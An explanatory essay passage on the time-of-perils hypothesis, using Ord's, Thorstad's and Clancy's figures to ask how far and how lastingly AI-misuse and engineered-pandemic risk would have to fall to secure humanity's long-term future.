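If each of the 18 premises were necessary, independent of the others and 75 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all were true would be 0.56 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it would be 0.00038 per cent. Bernard offers these figures only as illustrations, and they are probably too low. An AI able to stop engineered pandemics would probably be able to stop a misaligned rival too, so the premises tend to be true or false together, and some may not be needed. At 90 per cent each, the chance would be 15 per cent. He still thinks it reasonable to give this version of the hypothesis a low probability, and says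 that anyone who relies on it alone must be comfortable acting on chances below 1 per cent.

### What a closing misuse window would have to look like

The time-of-perils hypothesis concerns existential risk, so it could be true even if the window for AI misuse never closed. Ransomware gangs could attack hospitals for the next thousand years without threatening humanity's survival. Even catastrophic misuse usually falls far short of extinction. Bernard cites a forecasting tournament in which participants thought AI was 10 to 100 times less likely to cause extinction than a catastrophe. A disaster that left survivors would count as existential only if civilisation never recovered.

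The window could also close without making the hypothesis true. On Ord's figures, permanently removing the risk from engineered pandemics would cut total existential risk from about 17 to about 14 per cent per century. If nothing else changed, the expected value of the future in the simple model would rise from 4.9 centuries to 6.1. According to a summary of Thorstad's *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, cutting biological risk by 1 per cent would cut the total by 1 per cent if it were the only risk, but by less than 0.2 per cent with Ord's other risks included.

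A misuse window would easily be short enough, since the forecasts in earlier sections concern years or decades and the shortest peril in Thorstad's table lasts two centuries. The required fall in risk would be much harder to achieve. A risk of 0.01 per cent per century is about one chance in a million per year, and that total would have to include misuse and every other source of risk.

How far misuse risk has to fall depends on whose estimate of the present risk is right. Clancy used an earlier forecasting tournament to derive yearly extinction risks from new biotechnology. The experts' figures add up to about 2.3 per cent over a century, which would have to fall more than 200-fold to reach 0.01 per cent. The generalist forecasters' figures add up to about 0.016 per cent, which is already close to that level. By comparison, the steepest fall described earlier was in hijackings of American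 aircraft, which dropped about 15-fold in one year and later rose again.

Even rare rises of that kind would greatly shorten humanity's expected future. With existential risk at a constant 0.01 per cent per century, that future would last about 10,000 centuries, but it would shrink to about 480 if new weapons pushed the risk back to 20 per cent in one century out of every 100. A defence against today's pathogens would therefore lend the hypothesis little support unless it also worked against weapons not yet invented, or something reliably prevented people from building them.

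Nobody could confirm such a low risk by watching for catastrophes, because it would take about 3 million years without one to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the yearly chance is below one in a million. People can also only examine a record in which humanity survived. The evidence would have to come from how the defences work, such as tests showing that filters and sealed shelters stop pathogens their designers had never seen.

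Governments do not need to settle whether the time-of-perils hypothesis is true before spending money on prevention. Thorstad accepts that some efforts to reduce existential risk may be worth their cost for the people alive today, and an engineered pandemic that killed a million people would be worth preventing however long humanity lasts.
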